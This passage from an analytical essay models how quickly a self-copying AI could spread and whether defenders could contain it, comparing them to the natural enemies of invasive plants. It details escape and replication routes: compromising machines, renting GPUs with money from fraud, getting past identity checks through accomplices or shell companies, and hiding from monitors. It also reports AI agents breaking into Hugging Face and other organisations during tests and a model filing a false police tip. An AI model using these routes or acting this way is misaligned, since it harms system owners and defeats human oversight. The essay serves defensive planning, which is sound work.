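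Protected machines slow growth even when the AI has plenty of computing power. The test network's doubling time of 38 hours would become about 16 days if one machine in ten were vulnerable, and about 32 days if one in twenty were, assuming the AI picks targets at random and spends as long on a protected machine as on a vulnerable one. A quick check could shorten these times by ruling out many protected machines, while security software and barriers between parts of a network would lengthen them.

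An AI could rent machines instead of breaking into them. Renting one GPU able to run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The AI would need an income, and the doubling time would depend on how quickly each copy could pay for another. If each copy earned twice its running costs, and setting up a new one cost as much as running it for a month, each copy would need a month to save for the next and the population would double monthly.

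Renting also requires an account and sometimes proof of identity. Every model failed the identity check in AISI's 2025 tests, although the institute expected results to improve with better image generators. A human accomplice could provide the account and the money. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use AI agents to automate known attacks than about an AI that escapes on its own. Such criminals would pay nothing extra to use stolen machines.

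### A range of doubling times

The figures below range from about an hour to about a month.

| Basis | Main assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Four-country chain (Air and colleagues) | Every attempt succeeds and a new target is always available | 54 minutes |
| Same time per attempt, 33% success | A new target is always available | 2.2 hours |
| Same time per attempt, 6% success | A new target is always available | 11 hours |
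| Test network (Guan and colleagues) | Every machine is vulnerable | 38 hours, on average |
| Same network pace, one machine in ten vulnerable | Protected machines take as long to try as vulnerable ones | 16 days |
| Same network pace, one machine in twenty vulnerable | Protected machines take as long to try as vulnerable ones | 32 days |
| Rented machines | Each copy needs a month to pay for another | about 30 days |

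The fastest figure is close to the early doubling times of Mirai and Conficker, but it requires conditions that an AI would rarely find on the internet. The 38-hour figure is based on a whole population instead of a single chain, but the test network was still unusually easy to attack. For the open-weight models in these experiments, a doubling time of days or weeks therefore seems more realistic than an hour. The doubling time has no firm upper limit, because the population might not grow at all if suitable targets were too scarce or the copies could not earn enough to cover their costs.

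Newer models will probably shorten these times. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. More skilled models would fail less often, and faster processors would speed up the hundreds of steps that each break-in required on the test network. Neither would make the weights transfer faster. Even if it broke in instantly and never failed, an AI that had to send 119 gigabytes to each new machine over a one-gigabit connection would need at least about 16 minutes to double its number of copies.

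## Whether defenders act as accumulating enemies of self-copying AI

The copying experiments suggest that self-copying AI could have a doubling time of anywhere from about an hour to about a month. This range can be used to test the argument that defenders would end an outbreak before it spread too widely. For the argument to hold, defences must begin to form, accumulate, arrive before the copies have doubled too many times, and reduce the number of copies.

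### Noticing the AI

A growing population gives defenders more and more chances to find a copy. Suppose each copy has an even chance of discovery within D days, independently of the others. The risk builds up with every day that every copy runs. By time t, a population that started as one copy and doubles every T days has run for a total of (2^(t/T) − 1) × T/ln 2 copy-days. The chance that somebody has found at least one copy therefore reaches one half when the population is

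1 + 0.69 D/T copies.

Mandiant's median dwell time gives D = 14 days. An AI that doubled every 38 hours would have about seven copies when their combined running time reached D, four and a half days after it started. One that doubled every 54 minutes would have about 260 copies at that point, after seven hours. One that doubled every 32 days and hid as well as a spy (D = 122 days) would have about four copies, after two months. More copies make detection more likely, just as abundance makes a plant more likely to catch a disease, so defenders resemble natural enemies in this respect.

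People may find a copy without recognising what it means, which weakens the defence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They entered its main systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, about two and a half days later, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI took much longer. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents but decided the test could continue. Employees began to see signs that an agent had escaped only on the weekend of 18–19 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). In the three weeks between the alert and that weekend, an AI that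 doubled every 38 hours would have grown from one copy to about 10,000.

Another incident that month went unnoticed for longer. On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The website had marked it as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

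A single message in a spam folder gives investigators only one thing to find, so the 72 days are a poor estimate of how long a growing population would go unnoticed. But other incidents also suggest that victims can't be relied on to notice. When Anthropic told three organisations that its models had broken into their systems during tests, two said they had not detected the break-ins, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

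Once defenders know what to look for, they can search widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, that the company discovered only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents as serious as the four.

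A developer can search this way only if it holds the records. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the American research institute RAND, points out that people can run and modify openly available models without anyone monitoring them. If an AI ran on such a model, the first evidence would have to come from the machines it entered or the networks it used.

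### How defences add up

Predators starve or leave when their prey becomes scarce, so the prey can recover. But a patch stays in place after an outbreak fades, and a software maker can give the same patch to every customer. Defences against software should therefore build up more reliably than fungi on a plant.

Guan and colleagues argue that this would not stop an AI worm like theirs, because the worm looks for any known flaw, faulty setting or reused password on each machine. It can use a newly published flaw within hours, and it doesn't need zero-days.

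Suppose an AI can use ten flaws, each present on a fifth of machines independently of the others. Then 89% of machines have at least one of them. If every owner patches the same flaw, 87% are still open to attack. After five patches the share is 67%, and after nine it is 20%. The first patches hardly slow the AI because most machines have several flaws, so most of the reduction comes from the last few. In this example, patches add up only if owners install them faster than the AI learns to use new flaws.

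Defences aimed at the program itself work whichever flaw it uses. The worm built by Guan and colleagues left recognisable traces that network monitoring could look for. Its copies sent regular signals over unusual network channels, added their own login keys to captured machines, and tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and warn that an attacker could use the same model's reasoning to avoid detection.

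Some defences work against almost any intruder. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments, which their test network lacked, and checking the identity of users and programs at every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. They also recommend removing unneeded software and using AI to look for weaknesses before an attacker does.

Dividing a network into segments can stop an outbreak even if the AI is fast. If each copy can reach only two other machines, and one machine in three is vulnerable, a copy produces at most two-thirds of a new copy on average. The outbreak then dies out however long each break-in takes. An AI might steal an administrator's password and use it to cross between segments, so the barriers have to stop stolen credentials as well as software exploits.

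Controlling access to computing power is another general defence. Running a model on a stolen GPU uses electricity and slows the owner's work, so data-centre operators could watch for unexplained use. Cloud companies could also check who rents their machines. These measures would be less effective against a model small enough to run on ordinary computers, or against copies that send their requests to a model elsewhere.

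Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how quickly one organisation can strengthen its defences. Within days, Hugging Face had closed the routes that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what could run on its systems and changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach staff within minutes, any day of the week. The tighter rules and faster alerts would also help against a different intruder. But they protect only Hugging Face unless other organisations adopt them, whereas a software maker's patch is available to all its users.

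### When defences arrive in time

The table combines the measured delays with four doubling times. Each delay is the response lag plus 1.44 patch-adoption half-lives, and dividing it by the doubling time T gives the number of doublings before growth stops. The verdict in the last column is based on an acceptable limit of 1,000 copies, or about ten doublings, so the AI stays below the limit only if T is longer than a tenth of the delay.

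| Response | Delay | Doublings, T = 54 minutes | Doublings, T = 38 hours | Doublings, T = 16 days | Doublings, T = 32 days | T at which the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, median delay for files missed at first | 7 days | 187 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 17 hours |
| Unknown flaw, emergency response | 13.6 days | 362 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 33 hours |
| Known flaw, patch available from the start | 26.7 days | 712 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 days |
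| Zero-day, patch seven days after the first attack | 33.7 days | 898 | 21 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 days |
| Unknown flaw, typical response | 74.7 days | 1,992 | 47 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.5 days |
| Unknown flaw, AI that hides as well as a spy | 182.7 days | 4,872 | 115 | 11 | 5.7 | 18 days |
| Flaw in routers, patch available from the start | 334.7 days | 8,925 | 211 | 21 | 10 | 33 days |

The typical response assumes that defenders notice the AI after 14 days, the median dwell time, get a patch in 34 days, the median for open-source software, and install it with a half-life of 18.5 days. The emergency response assumes that they notice the AI in two and a half days, as Hugging Face did, write a patch in two days, as developers did for Heartbleed, and install it with a half-life of 6.3 days, as recorded for the OpenSSL flaw of 2002. No organisation has achieved all three emergency speeds in one outbreak.

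For a previously unknown flaw, defenders working at their usual pace therefore respond in time only if the number of copies takes more than about a week to double. If they treat the outbreak as an emergency, that threshold falls to about a day and a half. Both thresholds would halve if the limit were a million copies instead of a thousand, and would be 50% longer if it were 100. With a doubling time of 54 minutes, every response in the table is far too slow, because the ten doublings needed to reach a thousand copies take only nine hours.

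Defenders could well do better than the table suggests. It counts 14 days to notice the AI, but defenders would find the first copy sooner if many were running. Automatic updates could also make installation much faster. If machines installed the emergency patch with a half-life of ten hours, as Windows Update once achieved, the verdict would change at about 12 hours. AI can speed up investigation as well. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that it says would usually take days. Commercial AI services blocked some of the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company ran an openly available model on its own machines. It now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack.

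There are equally good reasons to think defenders would do worse. The machines that can run a large model are mostly servers, and companies took a median of 125 days to patch the WebLogic server software. With that half-life and a patch available from the start, the AI would stay below 1,000 copies only if its doubling time were at least about 18 days, instead of 2.7. If the AI used five flaws one after another, its doubling time would have to be at least about 13 days, even if a patch for each flaw came out immediately and spread with a half-life of 18.5 days. Machines that stay unpatched for months would allow still more growth.

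Advances in AI could help either side. If they halved both the self-copying AI's doubling time and every delay in the defenders' response, the AI would still double the same number of times before a defence took effect. An advance helps defenders only if it shortens their delays by a larger proportion than it shortens the doubling time.

### Shrinking the population

Patching leaves existing copies running, so the population shrinks only if each copy makes, on average, fewer than one new copy before defenders shut it down (sR/T < 1).

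If the removal half-life R were 14 days and every machine was vulnerable, each copy of an AI that doubled every 38 hours would produce an average of 8.8 new copies before it was removed. The population would shrink only after patching had reduced the vulnerable share to about 11%. In Qualys's records, companies took more than six months to fix about 89% of instances of known exploited flaws, and the AI would have run out of machines long before then. If the AI doubled every 16 days, each copy would produce just under one new copy even without patching, so the population would slowly shrink. Patching and removal work better together, because patching gives defenders more time to find each copy, and removal clears the machines that patching leaves infected.

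Copies on rented machines should be easier to remove than copies on stolen ones. A cloud company has its customers' payment details and can close at once every account it links to the AI. If cloud companies halved the number of copies every two days and the population otherwise doubled monthly, every fifteen copies would produce an average of one new copy before being removed.

METR, which researches whether AI systems have dangerous abilities, was less reassuring in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale outside human control. The agents could pay for computing power with money from fraud, use shell companies to get past identity checks, and spread their hardware over many small sites that the authorities would struggle to find. If police seized half of those sites every six months, and the AI's income let it double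 monthly, each copy would leave six successors before a seizure.

A critic could reply that a larger operation is easier to detect because it needs more money, electricity and GPUs. Governments can also make it hard to buy GPUs anonymously, even if they can't prevent fraud. These limits might keep the population small without eliminating it. Whether that counts as success depends on how much harm a few hundred copies could do. Plant ecologists usually consider a weed controlled once it is rare, but a single surviving copy of an AI could start a new outbreak as soon as it found an unpatched flaw.

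*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three more drastic responses to an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools used against the AI. Vermeer chose measures that one government could, in principle, carry out quickly and alone.

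An internet shutdown would stop the AI from copying itself between networks, but every copy would keep running. Defenders would need about three weeks to reduce 20,000 copies to one if they removed half of the remaining copies every day and a half, about as fast as companies restored their machines after the CrowdStrike crash. They would need more than six months if each halving took 14 days. During the shutdown, owners could not download patches, security companies could not send signatures, and hospitals, banks and power companies would lose services they depend on. Any surviving copy could start spreading again when the connections returned.

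A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. The pulse could destroy copies of the AI that nobody had found, but copies outside the area or on protected hardware could survive. It would also destroy many other machines, including those that defenders and emergency services needed.

Specialised AI tools are the closest of the three to biological control, since defenders would release an enemy chosen for its target. The tools could search for copies and remove them, or enter vulnerable machines and repair the flaws. Speed would matter a great deal. In Shakkottai and Srikant's model, a self-spreading patch worked far better when it spread faster than the worm than when it only matched the worm's speed. A tool that entered machines without their owners' permission would itself be a self-copying program,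 and a mistake in it could do as much damage as the intruder.

### A slow AI that hides and a fast one that is conspicuous

Speed alone does not decide the outcome. In one hypothetical case, the number of copies of an AI doubles every 32 days, and the AI hides as well as a spy, so defenders take 122 days to find half of its copies. Somebody probably first finds a copy after about two months, when the AI has done little harm. If the finder shares a description and other organisations search their records, they may remove all the remaining copies.

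If every organisation instead treats its copy as an isolated intrusion, each copy leaves an average of 3.8 successors before defenders remove it. The population then doubles about every 43 days and reaches about 340 after a year. It keeps growing even though, in a sense, its enemies have been active almost from the start. Some invasive plant populations also keep growing despite having many enemies.

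In the other case, an AI doubles every 54 minutes and does not try to hide. It can use 20,000 GPUs and fills them in about 13 hours. Owners notice quickly because their machines stop doing their normal work. Defenders could keep it below 1,000 copies only with a measure that takes effect within nine hours, such as a filter, an automatic update or a cloud company disconnecting its customers. A patch written the following week would help with the clean-up but would come much too late to stop the growth.

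The clean-up might then go well. If owners restored half of the machines still affected every day and a half, and closed the flaw as they did so, the last copy would disappear after about three weeks. If they left the flaw open, the AI could retake the restored machines within hours.

The fast, conspicuous AI would run for about 43,000 copy-days in total during a successful clean-up. The slow, hidden one would pass that total after about 410 days and continue to grow. If harm is proportional to the time copies spend running, the slow outbreak would become the more harmful one only after that point. But if an AI could do irreversible harm in a few days, the size of the early peak would matter far more than how long the outbreak lasted.

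Defenders act more like accumulating enemies when the AI spreads slowly, because one discovery has time to improve the defences that later copies meet. When it spreads fast, defenders need protection already in place. What they learn may help them against the next AI, as the worms of 2003 and 2004 led to better protection in later years.

### Enemies, immunity or a management agency

Natural enemies are not always the best comparison for defenders. Teams that hunt for intruders resemble predators because they remove individual copies and find them more easily when there are many. But companies pay these teams whether or not the AI is common, so unlike predators that run out of food, they could in principle keep hunting until the last copy is gone. In practice, defenders' attention also declines. The Conficker worm survived for years partly because internet providers had more urgent threats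 to deal with.

Patches and signatures are more like a host's immunity than like accumulating enemies. If the computer network is the host and the AI is the disease, the important measure is the share of machines with effective protection, and many different defences may achieve little. The AI population shrinks when the protected share exceeds 1 − T/R, where T is the doubling time and R is the removal half-life. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for herd immunity. With a doubling time of 38 hours and a removal half-life of 14 days, 89% of the initially vulnerable machines would need protection. With a doubling time of 54 minutes, 99.7% would.

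The CrowdStrike update harmed the machines it was supposed to protect, much as an immune system can attack the body. A protected machine can also become vulnerable again when its owner installs software with new flaws.

Governments, cloud companies and large software makers are more like an agency that manages invasive species. They can choose a target, share information, pay for a search and order other people to act. The clearest successes against invasive plants came from deliberate biological control, so this comparison may be the most hopeful. It also implies that the outcome depends on what these organizations decide. According to RAND's work on emergency preparedness, developers' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, officials may spend the first days deciding whether there is an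 emergency.

Unlike a fungus infecting a plant, a government may also need to know who is responsible before it acts. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants identified attribution, meaning finding out who or what was behind the attack, as key to shaping the international response. If officials suspected that a foreign government controlled the AI, they might hesitate to share what they knew with the country where most of the copies were running.

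The comparison people choose affects how they prepare for an outbreak. If defenders were simply enemies that gathered over time, the main question would be how long to wait. Comparing defence to immunity draws attention to the machines that nobody updates. Comparing it to an agency draws attention to legal powers, emergency contacts and rehearsals, which can cut days from the response if they are arranged before any AI appears. All three comparisons can apply in one outbreak. Existing protection has to work in the first hours, response teams can act within days, and governments may take weeks to agree on a plan.

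The analogy with introduced species has other limits. An introduced plant leaves behind enemies that evolved alongside it, but a self-copying AI has no native range. It also encounters defences built to stop earlier intruders, including firewalls, antivirus software and security teams. For the AI, enemy release can only mean that these defences are poorly suited to stopping it. How poorly suited they are depends on the particular programs and machines, so it cannot be estimated from ecological averages.

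Plants adapt to their enemies over generations, through chance variation and selection. An AI might read a published patch or security report and change its methods the same day. Defenders can learn just as deliberately, using similar AI models. Unlike a plant's enemies, they can also redesign the environment by separating networks or changing how machines prove their identity. How quickly either side learns depends on the skill of its AI, its access to information and its permission to act, so the history of plants offers little guidance on which would learn faster.
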